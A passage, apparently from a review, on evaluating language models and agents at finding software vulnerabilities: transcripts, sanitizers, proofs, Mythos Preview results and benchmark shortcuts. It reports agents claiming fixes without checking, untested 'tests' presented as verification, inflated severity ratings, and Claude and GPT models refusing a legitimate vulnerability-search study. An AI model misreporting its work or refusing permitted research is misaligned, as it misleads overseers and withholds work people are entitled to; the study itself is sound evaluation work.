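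The written answers suggest a reason. DeepSeek Chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Models typically responded to an alarm by looking for the supposedly missing check and finding it, but they more often repeated an assurance as fact. Qwen Plus was an exception, disputing assurances slightly more often than alarms.

Proving that a check is absent is harder than finding one that is present, so the models might have been unable to refute the false assurances. To test this, the researchers asked DeepSeek Chat to check each claim separately. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, which suggests it could usually have caught them. But it also rejected 45% of the true warnings, compared with 2% of the true assurances, so some of its success against false alarms may come from a general distrust of warnings rather than careful checking.

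Telling models to be careful didn't reliably help. When assurances were false, rewording them as claims to verify raised DeepSeek Chat's detection rate from 64% to 82% on the original functions, but the gain on new ones was too small to distinguish from chance. Checking every claim in a separate step and showing the model which ones the code contradicted worked better, raising detection from 54% to 66% on 300 new pairs. Qwen Plus gained half as much, which could again be chance.

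The prompt gave the models some reason to trust the notes, because it described the analysis as exact for the function's code. A human reviewer might reasonably rely on a tool with that description, and people are known to over-trust automated aids. The result shows that some of the models' verdicts rested on a claim that the code contradicted, not that the models couldn't analyse the code. An answer that cites the false claim may even be a faithful explanation of such a verdict.

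Most verdicts didn't change. Given false assurances, DeepSeek Chat stopped flagging ten of the 83 vulnerable functions and started flagging one. But as with renamed variables, an unchanged verdict doesn't show that a model relied on the code. Kimi K2.6, the only new model without a positive asymmetry, flagged 79% of functions with true notes and cleared only 22% of the fixed ones.

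## Reading agent transcripts for hypotheses and tests

An agent's *transcript* records, in order, what it wrote as it worked, which tools it called and what they returned. A reader can check whether the agent looked for the relevant facts before it settled on an answer, and what it did when a fact contradicted its guess. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey of such records, argues that readers need this information because a correct final answer isn't enough to make an agent trustworthy.

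An example from Storhaug and colleagues shows how much a final answer can leave out. Their agent, Favia, decides whether a given commit fixed a given CVE. In one CVE, the VLC media player converted a 64-bit number to 32 bits when allocating memory for a downloaded update. The commit in question added an error check to unrelated code that handles XML. Two other systems built on language models accepted it as the fix, partly because it prevented "undefined behavior", a general term for operations whose effects a programming language doesn't specify.

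Favia rejected the commit, and the reason in its answer was that the commit changed a different function in a different file. But the transcript shows that Favia had also looked up the vulnerable function and found it already repaired. This is stronger evidence for rejecting the commit, because a commit can't fix a flaw that is already gone.

### Coding the steps

To compare many transcripts, researchers *code* them, which means they label the steps using a fixed scheme. The table gives invented examples of four signs they look for, all based on the unchecked badge function.

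| Sign | Example | What a coder could mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| A specific hypothesis | A name of 16 or more letters from the web form will overflow `label` | The function may handle text unsafely |
| A test that could refute it | Opening the calling code to see whether it limits the length | Rereading the `strcpy` line |
| Revision after contrary evidence | Finding a limit in the calling code and withdrawing the suspicion | Finding the limit, then reporting some other flaw without checking it |
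| Abandonment | Moving on without finding out where the name comes from | Moving on because the calling code rules out the overflow |

The most detailed scheme for labeling agent transcripts comes from outside security. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents on tasks from eight scientific fields, such as working out the structure of a molecule. They labeled each step as stating a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing a prediction, justifying a conclusion, updating a belief or committing to a hypothesis, and they linked steps that depended on each other. The links show whether an agent made a new guess after a test failed, which appears as a loop, or made a series of unconnected tool calls, which appears as a line.

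| What the transcripts contained | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| A result that the agent ignored | 68% |
| A claim that the agent never tested | 53% |
| A belief revised because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

These figures probably make the agents look worse than they were. One ignored result seems to be enough for a transcript to count, so longer transcripts are more likely to count. An agent whose first guess is right also has nothing to revise. Some tasks were set procedures with little to find out, and agents ignored results in 82% of transcripts on those tasks, compared with a still high 60% on tasks that required hypotheses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling and was also one of the three models tested, along with GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120b.

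Coders also can't label what an agent doesn't write down. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own work spent 83% of its steps on tests and recorded no updates to its beliefs. The agent could still go through cycles of hypotheses and tests, but it was hard to trace which evidence had changed its beliefs. It may have learned from its results without recording what it learned.

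### Thousands of hypotheses

The largest count of hypotheses and tests in vulnerability searches comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*. They collected 300 runs in which Qwen3.8-Flash searched open-source projects for any vulnerabilities it could find. The same model, running in separate agent software, labelled each step as forming a hypothesis, verifying one or doing something else. Verification included tracing data between functions, running the program and building an input to trigger the suspected flaw.

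| | Total | Average per run |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses formed | 9,551 | 32 |
| Taken to verification | 7,301 | 24 |
| Abandoned during verification, without a conclusion | 4,576 | 15 |
| Remaining verification attempts | 2,725 | 9 |

Verification took 73.8% of the running time and forming hypotheses took 7.3%. Zhang and colleagues calculate that verifying a hypothesis took 11.1 times as long as forming one.

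The agent began checking about three-quarters of its hypotheses, so it evidently didn't just report whatever looked suspicious. The human analysts described earlier also formed more hypotheses than they tested. But the counts don't show whether the agent's checks were any good. Running time is a poor measure of care, because building and running a large program can take minutes however little thought goes into it. The labelling rule also counted every step that could have belonged to either category as verification. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe 73.8% as an upper bound and 7.3% as a lower bound.

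The abandoned attempts are the hardest to interpret. The paper reports that the agent dropped them before reaching a conclusion, but elsewhere it says verification ends when the agent either confirms a vulnerability or abandons the hypothesis. Neither outcome covers a hypothesis that the agent disproved. If the annotating model used only these two categories, some of the 4,576 abandoned attempts may be cases where the agent found a check that made the code safe and rightly moved on. Others may be sensible decisions to drop an unpromising lead because the agent's budget was limited.

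Using the same model as agent and annotator makes this worse, because a model that mistakes rereading a line for testing a hypothesis is likely to make the same mistake when it labels the transcript. The 95% confidence interval for verification time, 71.7% to 75.5%, covers variation between runs but not labelling errors. The results also describe only one model. Zhang and colleagues left Claude and GPT models out of their wider evaluation because those models refused the task.

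In *CyberGym-E2E*, a smaller study of a stronger model, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) examined 200 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.5 trying to find, trigger and repair flaws in C and C++ projects. In successful runs, the agent typically searched for the relevant code, worked out what would trigger the flaw, built an input and refined it according to the results. In some failed runs it gave up after a few hypotheses had failed, and in others it tried arbitrary inputs without analysing the code. It also sometimes claimed to have repaired a flaw without checking. Shi and colleagues don't count how often each pattern occurred.

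They also gave agents a second attempt at the tasks they had failed. Without guidance, the agents tended to repeat similar mistakes. When Opus 4.5 started afresh with a summary of its first attempt and an explanation of why that attempt had failed, its overall success rate rose from 34.1% to 41.2%. In some cases, the agent could evidently use contrary evidence even though it hadn't worked out for itself what had gone wrong.

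### Whether the steps mattered

A transcript full of searches and file reads doesn't show that the agent needed them. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) tested this on a narrower task, in which agents decided which warnings from static analysers were false alarms. The researchers read 256 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4, working as an agent, correctly dismissed a false alarm. The same model had accepted each of these warnings as real when prompted with only the suspect file and basic project information.

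One warning was that a user could control part of a file name. The agent opened the helper class that supplied the text and found that it always returned the word "bar", whatever the user typed. Another warning depended on a branch that would run only if 7 × 18 + 106 were 200 or less. The agent calculated that the total was 232 and concluded that the branch could never run. Both checks were real tests because a different result would have supported the warning.

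The agent opened at least one file besides the suspect one in 51% of these transcripts, and cited evidence from such a file in 25%. But the researchers chose these transcripts because the agent was right. In the same benchmark, the agent wrongly dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities, so its reason for dismissing a warning may be unsound.

The most informative experiment used 50 warnings about C and C++ code newer than the model's training data. Twenty-two were false alarms and 28 were real. The researchers gave one version of the model every file that the agent had opened, but no chance to search step by step:

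| What Claude Sonnet 4 worked with | False alarms dismissed, of 22 | Real warnings dismissed, of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect file | 8 | 1 |
| The suspect file and a different prompt | 17 | 9 |
| All the files the agent had opened | 8 | 1 |
| Tools to search step by step | 21 | 1 |

The extra files alone made no difference, so the agent's success must have depended on how it worked through them. The different prompt mostly made the model more likely to dismiss warnings of either kind.

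However, many of the warnings needed very little security reasoning. When the researchers restricted the agent to a single turn, it lost 14 of its correct verdicts, 12 of which were about whether a variable was ever used. The full agent had settled those 12 by searching for later uses. Such a search does test a hypothesis, but it's far simpler than establishing whether an attacker can reach a flaw.

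Extra steps can also make a verdict worse. DeepSeek Chat correctly dismissed 145 warnings in response to a plain prompt but accepted them when it worked as an agent. In one case, the program encoded its output safely, which ruled out the flaw described in the warning. The agent still called the code vulnerable, citing an exposed error message and missing cookie settings. Someone coding the transcript might count this change of subject as revision, but the agent should have revised its verdict on the original warning.

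### What experts noticed

In *CREBench*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had human experts read six transcripts of agents reverse engineering small encryption programs. The agents had to identify the encryption method, extract its key, rewrite the program's encryption code and find the input the program would accept. The experts noticed that agents often saw a familiar constant or table, named one method at once and then kept trying to confirm it. People usually narrowed down the possibilities first, then looked for details that would distinguish the remaining candidates.

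The agents also struggled to change course. Experts can sometimes find the accepted input without knowing exactly which method a program uses. Some agents kept trying to confirm the method's name even though they already had enough information to skip that step.

Six transcripts are too few to show how common this is, but the wrong answers in the full test fit the description. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly named AES, the best-known method, 306 times, and GPT-5.2 did so 181 times. The correct answer was often a less familiar method with a similar structure. The malware analyst who recognised Blowfish also started from a familiar pattern, but then tested the guess.

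More testing isn't necessarily a sign of better reasoning. Chen and colleagues also counted how often agents used a debugger in 9,605 attempts. Attempts without one averaged 33 points out of 100, while those with eight or more debugger calls averaged 13. In the successful attempts the researchers read, agents tended to use the debugger to confirm a specific point. In failed ones, they often paused the program, read some instructions and started again without using what they had found. Harder programs probably explain part of the gap, since an agent that solves a puzzle quickly has no reason to open a debugger.

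In *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a different problem when they had two agent systems, both using Claude Sonnet 4.5, try to break into a practice network of 46 machines and move from one machine to another. One system ruled out a possible attack because the software's version number didn't match, although such attacks sometimes work on other versions. The researchers write that skilled testers usually try an attack when they are unsure it will work, while the agents assumed it wouldn't and moved on.

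The other system got into a machine but lost its connection eight times over three runs. Each time it broke in again and carried on without first making the connection more stable, which Tung and colleagues say a skilled tester would have done at the start.

This comparison rests on the researchers' judgement of what an expert would do, not on observations of people attacking the same network. They describe the rejected attack only as "potentially working", so the agent may have been right to reject it. The evidence also comes from only six runs. *Insights Generator* (2026), which presents a system for finding patterns in transcripts, instructs its agents not to generalise from comparisons of fewer than 20. By that standard, the expert observations in both studies can suggest what to look for in larger samples but can't establish how agents generally behave.

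### Skipped steps as a sign of memory

A step that the agent skips can be informative. Favia has a tool for fetching the official report on a CVE, and nearly all its successful runs began by using it. Storhaug and colleagues treat an answer given without the report as a possible sign that the model relied on its memory of the CVE. On their harder test set, the agent answered without the report in 24% of successful runs with Llama 3.3 70B, 0.8% with Gemma 3 27B and none with Qwen3 235B.

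The researchers read some of these transcripts and found that many of the commits only changed documentation or had nothing to do with security. An agent can reject such a commit without knowing anything about the CVE, so much of Llama's 24% may have been a reasonable way to save effort. The measure can also miss a model that remembers a CVE but fetches the report anyway.

*Sifting the Noise* searched 15,636 transcripts for phrases such as "training data" and "I've seen this before", and found no claim to have seen the test before. This is weak evidence, since a model can remember a test without saying so. The paper also ran a better check, giving three models only the names of the test cases and asking which were vulnerable. The models were right 50% to 52% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, so they hadn't memorised the answers by name, though they could still have recognised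 the code.

Storhaug and colleagues also used another model, GPT-OSS-120b, to sort Favia's wrong answers by cause. It attributed 58.7% of those on the harder test set to superficial association, in which the agent linked a commit to a CVE through keywords, file names or a general similarity. The researchers conclude that agents often stop without looking for evidence against their answer. However, GPT-OSS-120b was given only the agent's reasoning and tool calls, not the results. This input showed that the agent had opened a file but not what the file contained, so the model could not reliably judge whether the agent had ignored contrary evidence.

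### Tests that could not change the answer

Some steps look like tests but cannot refute anything. In four of the 256 successful transcripts from *Sifting the Noise*, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a small Java program to check how some suspicious code behaved. One of these programs tested a list much like the one in the earlier section on tracing. The agent's computer had no Java compiler, so the test never ran, but the agent still reached the right verdict. Someone labeling the transcript only by the agent's actions might count this as especially careful work.

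Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, warn that a tool call can become "a prop in a narrative" when an agent passes the wrong arguments or misreads the result. To judge reports more strictly, they propose listing every condition that must hold for a vulnerability to exist and calculating:

score = conditions backed by specific evidence / all conditions

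For the badge function, the four conditions might be that an attacker controls the name, that the name can have more than 15 letters, that nothing checks its length and that the copy isn't limited to the size of the buffer. A report with specific evidence for two of these would score 0.5. This score would expose vague reports, but an agent could choose its verdict first, look for supporting lines afterwards and still get full marks.

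A test can also be too coarse to locate an error. GPT-5.4 attempted one encryption puzzle twice, once in agent software that Chen and colleagues had written and once in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the first attempt, its hypothesis pointed to the right part of its code, which it rewrote several times, but each check showed only that the final output was still wrong. In Codex, it printed the intermediate values, compared them with information from the original program and found the error. Both transcripts contain hypotheses, tests and revisions, but only the tests in Codex could locate the mistake. A transcript therefore reflects the agent software as well as the model.

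Part of the reasoning may also be missing. According to Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4 returns some of its reasoning in encrypted form, which Codex can pass back to the model in later steps. A reader can't see whether the encrypted part includes an alternative hypothesis or a change of conclusion. The visible reasoning may be unfaithful, as the previous section explained. The tool calls and their results are firmer evidence because they record what the agent did. They can show that an agent opened the calling code before it gave its verdict, but not that the verdict would have changed if the code had contained a length check.

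## Confirming findings by running the program

Running the program can often show whether a flaw an agent reported is real, which a transcript of the agent's actions often can't. To test the unchecked badge function, an agent could pass it a 40-letter name. The program might keep running normally, because C doesn't check whether a write stays inside its buffer. Testers therefore build the program with a *sanitizer*, a tool that adds such checks and stops the program at the first bad memory access. If the sanitizer reports a write past the end of `label`, the overflow is real, regardless of the agent's explanation.

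The people who maintain a project can also confirm a report by accepting it, even if the flaw doesn't cause a crash. A *machine-checked proof*, a logical argument that a computer has verified step by step, can confirm that code is safe. A crash, a maintainer's acceptance and a proof each establish that a finding is true, but not how the model reached it. A fuzzer, for example, produces real crashes without reasoning about the code.

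### True reports from bad guesses

Suppose a model suggests inputs almost blindly, and each one has a chance *q* of crashing the program. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q*, the chance that a single attempt crashes the program, is 0.1%, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one crash. If the model reports only the inputs that caused a crash, all its reports will be true, even though nearly all its guesses were wrong.

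In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that they sent 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6 to the developers of the Firefox browser, and all 112 were real. They credit the sanitizer, which separates real memory errors from imagined ones. The result shows that this filter works, but not how many of the model's wrong guesses it removed.

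To judge whether luck could explain a finding, a reader needs to know how many attempts the model made and how many false reports came with each true one. The reader also needs to know how much of the code someone had pointed out to the model and whether the bug was already public.

Carlini and colleagues dealt with the last point by searching for *zero-days*, or previously unknown flaws. As they argue, a model can't have remembered such a bug from its training data, but it could still have found the bug by pattern matching, since new bugs often resemble old ones.

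A sanitizer also detects only some kinds of flaw. In a *logic bug*, software breaks an unwritten rule for how it should work, for example by showing one customer another customer's orders. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2, 2026) explains that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. It compares four ways of using language models to find them and reports that the simplest worked best. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because these are easy to verify, so their error rates may not carry over to logic bugs.

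### The search with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and initially limited access to selected partners. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a project's source code, a working copy of the program on an isolated machine, and a prompt that amounted to "find a security vulnerability". The model typically read the code, formed a hypothesis and ran the program to check it. They assigned each agent a different file to spread out the search, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. Another agent then reviewed each report and filtered out trivial ones.

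They ran this process about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000. It found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other bugs, though with that many attempts, luck could easily have played a part. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Two other results are harder to explain by luck. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Researchers had fuzzed FFmpeg for years without triggering the flaw, using far more inputs than the several hundred runs Mythos Preview needed. However the model found it, its search was much more selective than trying inputs at random.

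The other result came from a test that gave each model one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues graded the crashes by severity. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each produced at most about 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, while Mythos Preview produced 595. Extra runs can't explain the difference, because every model had the same number, but more guesses within each run might. The Qwen model in the previous section formed an average of 32 hypotheses per run.

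Independent evaluations of Mythos Preview mostly measured other abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found improvements on security puzzles and simulated attacks, where the testers already know the answers. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in developing exploits, which Epoch treats as separate from finding flaws.

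The better outside evidence on discovery comes from developers who had to fix the bugs. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, and that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla later fixed 271 vulnerabilities it found while testing Mythos Preview. The two searches may have differed in length and scope, so the numbers don't measure how much better the newer model was.

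### How many findings held up

Anthropic pays six security firms to check its models' findings in open-source software and publishes the totals (Anthropic, 2026). The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The November figures also include findings from other Claude models.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
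| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

If 94.2% of the candidates were real, there would be about one false finding for every 16 true ones. That is far better than the models in the earlier sections did on single functions, and a model that flags nearly everything would be unlikely to achieve it. But the firms had reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes those that look most serious, so a smaller share of the rest may be real. The model had also checked the candidates itself, so the percentage measures the whole process rather than the model's first guesses.

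Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also defines a real finding broadly, including duplicates of known bugs and bugs that maintainers decline to fix. A maintainer might decline because an attacker can't normally reach the code, in which case the model found a defect but wrongly judged it exploitable.

Severity ratings point to the same weakness. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) later reported that, among findings both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. An earlier check by Carlini and colleagues found closer agreement. Expert contractors gave exactly the same rating as the model on 89% of 198 reports. Maintainers know more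 than contractors about how people use their software, but they may have reasons to play down its flaws.

Garrity, who works for the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, doubts the high share of real findings partly because Anthropic's ledger then listed 245 withdrawn findings and 202 fixed ones. This objection is weak because Anthropic withdraws an entry if it duplicates a known issue or if someone edits its details, so many withdrawn findings may describe real bugs.

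Garrity also observed that maintainers had patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them, so those bugs may already have been known when the model found them. VulnCheck had earlier described an OpenSSL bug that AISLE, Fort's company, found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. Anthropic may still have found these bugs before the patches came out, since its reports wait in a queue. But a finding counts as a zero-day only if nobody had published it when the model searched, and a patch released after the search doesn't settle that.

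Bruce Schneier, a security expert who reportedly advises AISLE, complained in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic withholds details so that attackers can't use them before a fix is ready. But for each finding, it publishes a *hash* in the ledger, which is a short code computed from the full report. Once the report comes out, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed the text. Until then, outsiders can't check the findings themselves.

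Low patch counts are weak evidence that findings are false, because maintainers have limited time. Anthropic reports that some asked it to slow down its reporting. FuzzingBrain, a smaller project, sent far fewer reports than Anthropic, and maintainers dealt with a much larger share of them. It reported 62 new vulnerabilities in 26 open-source projects, of which maintainers confirmed 43 and patched 36.

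### What curl received

Most of the burden of false reports falls on maintainers, who have to work out what is wrong with each one. curl used to pay for valid vulnerability reports. By mid-2025, according to Ding and colleagues, about 20% of submissions were low-quality AI text and only around 5% were valid, so most of the invalid reports were not obvious AI text. Stenberg announced the end of the payments in January 2026 to remove the incentive for poor reports.

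Later reports came from much stronger models. Garrity writes that Mythos Preview produced five findings in curl, which the maintainers judged to be one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. The 45 findings from an Anthropic service in October, described in the first section, included five vulnerabilities and 36 ordinary bugs.

That October batch helps explain how Anthropic can report that 94.2% of findings are real while maintainers see few vulnerabilities. Of the 45 findings, 91% involved a real defect, but only 11% were vulnerabilities by curl's standard. Anthropic's percentage is closer to the 91% measure because it includes real bugs that fall outside what a project tries to protect against.

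The number of false reports also depends on the code. Imagine a detector that flags 90% of vulnerable functions and 1% of safe ones, and give it two projects with 10,000 functions each:

| Vulnerable functions in the project | True reports | False reports | False reports per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 11 |

The detector is equally good in both cases. People and tools have searched curl's code for years, so it probably contains few remaining vulnerabilities, and a high proportion of even a good model's reports about it will be false. Comparing two models fairly would require running them on the same code.

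### One function or a whole kernel

Carlini and colleagues' results led to a dispute over how much of the achievement was due to the model. In Fort's first response, eight small models all recognised the FreeBSD flaw, but Fort had given them only the relevant function and told them where its data came from. Critics replied that finding a flaw in a large codebase is very different from recognising it in a function someone has already picked out, and that the models raised many false alarms on the fixed version.

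Fort had already said that these tests were narrow and didn't search a whole codebase, but argued that a well-designed system would pick out the relevant code anyway, so the remaining step, recognising the flaw, didn't need an expensive model.

The OpenBSD flaw is a harder test of that argument because it depends on an unusual interaction between several calculations, whereas the FreeBSD flaw is an unchecked copy. Eight small models were given the OpenBSD function with a prompt that directed them to the calculations involved, but only GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole problem. Kimi K2 worked out part of it, and Qwen3 32B, which had recognised the FreeBSD flaw, called the OpenBSD code robust. One would expect this result if many of the models recognised a familiar kind of bug in FreeBSD and had nothing similar to go on in OpenBSD, but the OpenBSD problem may simply have been harder.

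Semgrep, a company that makes code scanners, ran a test closer to the original search. It gave tools to several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and asked them to find vulnerabilities in the files containing the two flaws. None identified either flaw, and most still failed when told which function to examine.

Fort then ran AISLE's scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel instead of the hand-picked function. The kernel has roughly 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. The scanner used GPT-5.4 Nano, the cheapest model in its family, and couldn't run code. Hundreds of findings passed its automatic review. Fort's team used other AI tools to help examine the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, and reported several bugs to FreeBSD. The maintainers had confirmed some by the time Fort published, and were still investigating others, including a memory error that appeared to be 26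 years old.

So a cheap model can find unknown bugs in a large codebase without a person choosing the function. But Fort doesn't say how many of the 30 to 40 findings were real, or how many real bugs were among the hundreds left unexamined. The scan of OpenBSD produced only "bug candidates", and Fort doesn't report that the scan found the 27-year-old flaw. Because the findings were the best of 35,000 cheap attempts, even true ones are the weakest kind of evidence about the model's reasoning.

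### The rerun with local models

clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, an independent rerun, provides the missing error rate on a smaller scale. It used AISLE's scanner with Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-20b, two open models that run on a single consumer graphics card. The rerun covered about 50 files, or 20,000 lines, in the part of FreeBSD that contains the flaw Mythos Preview found.

Both first runs missed that flaw. Gemma wrongly reported that the code had a length check, and so dismissed the overflow. GPT-OSS-20b flagged the function but rated the finding valid in only one of three review rounds and uncertain in the other two, so the scanner dropped it.

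The misses were partly bad luck. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further scans of the same file, and GPT-OSS-20b kept the finding in 11 of 14 further reviews. A reader could just as easily have concluded too much from the first runs if they had succeeded.

The false alarms were a more lasting problem. After several rounds of review, Gemma's first run had reduced 157 candidates to 30 findings. A check of all 30 against the source code showed that only one was a real defect, an unrelated bug that could make the program freeze.

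clearbluejar then had the same model trace each finding back to where an attacker's data enters, and reject the finding if that data couldn't reach the flagged code or if the code already limited the data. This cut Gemma's findings from 30 to five and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to four. The known flaw wasn't among Gemma's 30, so clearbluejar tested it separately, and it passed the check in all five attempts.

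The models could evidently do some of the vulnerability reasoning missing from their first verdicts, but they needed a separate instruction to do it. Despite the improvement, the filter may have discarded the one real defect, because the description of the five remaining findings suggests that they were all false alarms. One known defect is too few to estimate how often the filter would discard real ones.

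The three searches look quite different once the conditions are set side by side:

| | Mythos Preview on OpenBSD | Fort's scan of FreeBSD | First rerun with Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | About 1,000 agent runs | One pass over 35,000 files | One pass over 50 files |
| False findings | 5.8% of those reviewed, across all projects | Not reported | 29 of 30 |
| Where the model looked | Files that it had ranked itself | Every file | A part known to contain a flaw |
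| Was the bug already public? | No | No, for the new findings | Yes, for the target flaw |
| Did the model run the program? | Yes | No | No |

The error rates aren't a fair comparison of reasoning because of the difference in the last row. Mythos Preview could run the program and discard a wrong hypothesis when the program didn't crash, while the small models could only read the code. GPT-OSS-20b at least couldn't have memorised the answer, because it came out in 2025, before the FreeBSD flaw became public.

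### Proving that code is safe

A crash can confirm that code is vulnerable, but code that doesn't crash in testing may still be vulnerable. A tester could try a million names on the version of the badge function with the wrong `>` and miss the flaw if none had exactly 16 letters, whereas a proof covers every input.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs. Proofs about real software used to take experts years.

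OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes a method that started with the libraries' existing fuzz tests, small programs that pass generated data to a library. Software converted each test into a precise statement that the program never fails on any input up to a given size. Claude then had to write a proof of that statement for Rocq, a program that checks every step. The statements are about the compiled code, so a mistake introduced by the compiler couldn't go undetected.

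Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs in total (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. While writing the proofs, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

A proof is much better evidence of reasoning than the word "safe". Calling every function safe or spotting a length check isn't enough to produce one. To prove the checked badge function safe, Claude would have to show that any name passing the check fits into 16 bytes. In the version with `>`, that claim is false, so Rocq would reject the proof. An accepted proof therefore has to depend on the facts that make the code safe.

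The argument meets this standard, but the process that produced it may not. Rocq shows when a step fails, so Claude could try many versions and keep those that pass, and simpler programs have long found proofs by systematic search. But blind guessing is unlikely to produce proofs of this length, since one wrong step invalidates the whole proof.

The proofs also cover less than "123 secure libraries" might suggest. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they apply to 239 entry points, inputs under 64 MB, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Another program might call the same library in a way that no fuzz test does. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that any proof verifies only its own model and specification, and that choosing those well is now the harder part. They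 work for a company that sells verification, but the point doesn't depend on that.

In a smaller project, ten agents wrote a compression program called lean-zip and proved it correct with Lean, another proof checker. As quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), later tests by kirancodes.me, run with Claude's help, produced no memory errors in the application's own code over 105 million executions. But they found two bugs in places the proofs didn't cover, one of them in the supporting software that Lean programs need to run.

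Proofs that a program never crashes also don't rule out most logic bugs. For example, a library that never crashes could still let one user read another's files.

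## How cheaply each test can be passed without understanding

Producing a proof that Rocq accepts takes a lot of work, but a model can score well on some of the other tests with almost none. A good score can mislead if the test data contain a shortcut, if training has taught the model the test's format, or if the model recognises the test and behaves differently than it would in ordinary use.

Shortcuts are the best-supported way to pass these tests without understanding. Counting simple features of code matched the best fine-tuned models on PrimeVul, and length alone usually reveals which function in a pair is vulnerable. Cichoń and Dmitruk point to an even simpler shortcut in the published results table for PairVul, a set of Linux kernel functions and their fixes. A rule that calls every function vulnerable has the best F1 in that table, 0.67, even though it gets no pairs right.

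An evaluator can remove a shortcut by changing the data. Training and recognition are harder to deal with, because they depend on the model.

### Training on edited code

If renaming variables changes a model's verdicts, an obvious remedy is to train it on code with renamed variables. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested whether this teaches a model to ignore irrelevant features in general or only those varied in its training data. They used six small models, including CodeBERT and UniXcoder, and 11 kinds of edit that preserve the code's meaning.

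The table shows the average change from each model's score on unedited code. Scores are accuracy for Devign and F1 for VulDeePecker, another dataset of C and C++ code.

| Code used for training | Edited Devign | Edited VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | −2.5 points | −4.3 points |
| Same kind of edit as the test | −0.7 points | −0.8 points |
| A different kind of edit | −3.2 points | −5.9 points |

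Training on the same edit recovered an average of 69.0% of each model's loss on Devign and 66.2% on VulDeePecker. Training on a different edit made the loss slightly worse.

Training on a random mix of edits recovered part of the loss, even when the mix left out the edit used in the test. Risse and Böhme had expected this because some of their edits resemble each other (several add comments, for example). So training can help against edits that weren't in the training mix, but the benefit seems to depend on how similar the edits are. The losses were also small to begin with, and the models are far older than those of December 2026.

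Training on patched pairs had a similarly narrow effect. After ordinary training on Devign, the six models averaged 65.7% accuracy on Devign but only 43.4%, worse than guessing, on pairs made from its vulnerable functions and their fixes. Training on such pairs raised accuracy on the pairs to 59.8%, but those models scored only 55.9% on the ordinary Devign test.

### Fine-tuning with and without reasoning

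Huang and colleagues ran a larger experiment on newer models. They fine-tuned five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, each with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, on two datasets that share the same 24,747 vulnerable functions. One dataset also contains the fixed versions of these functions, and the other contains unrelated safe functions instead.

They trained two versions of each model, one to give only a verdict and one to write out its reasoning as well. Another model, given the correct answer and the developer's commit message, wrote the example reasoning.

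They looked for three symptoms of a model that has learned only what vulnerable code looks like:

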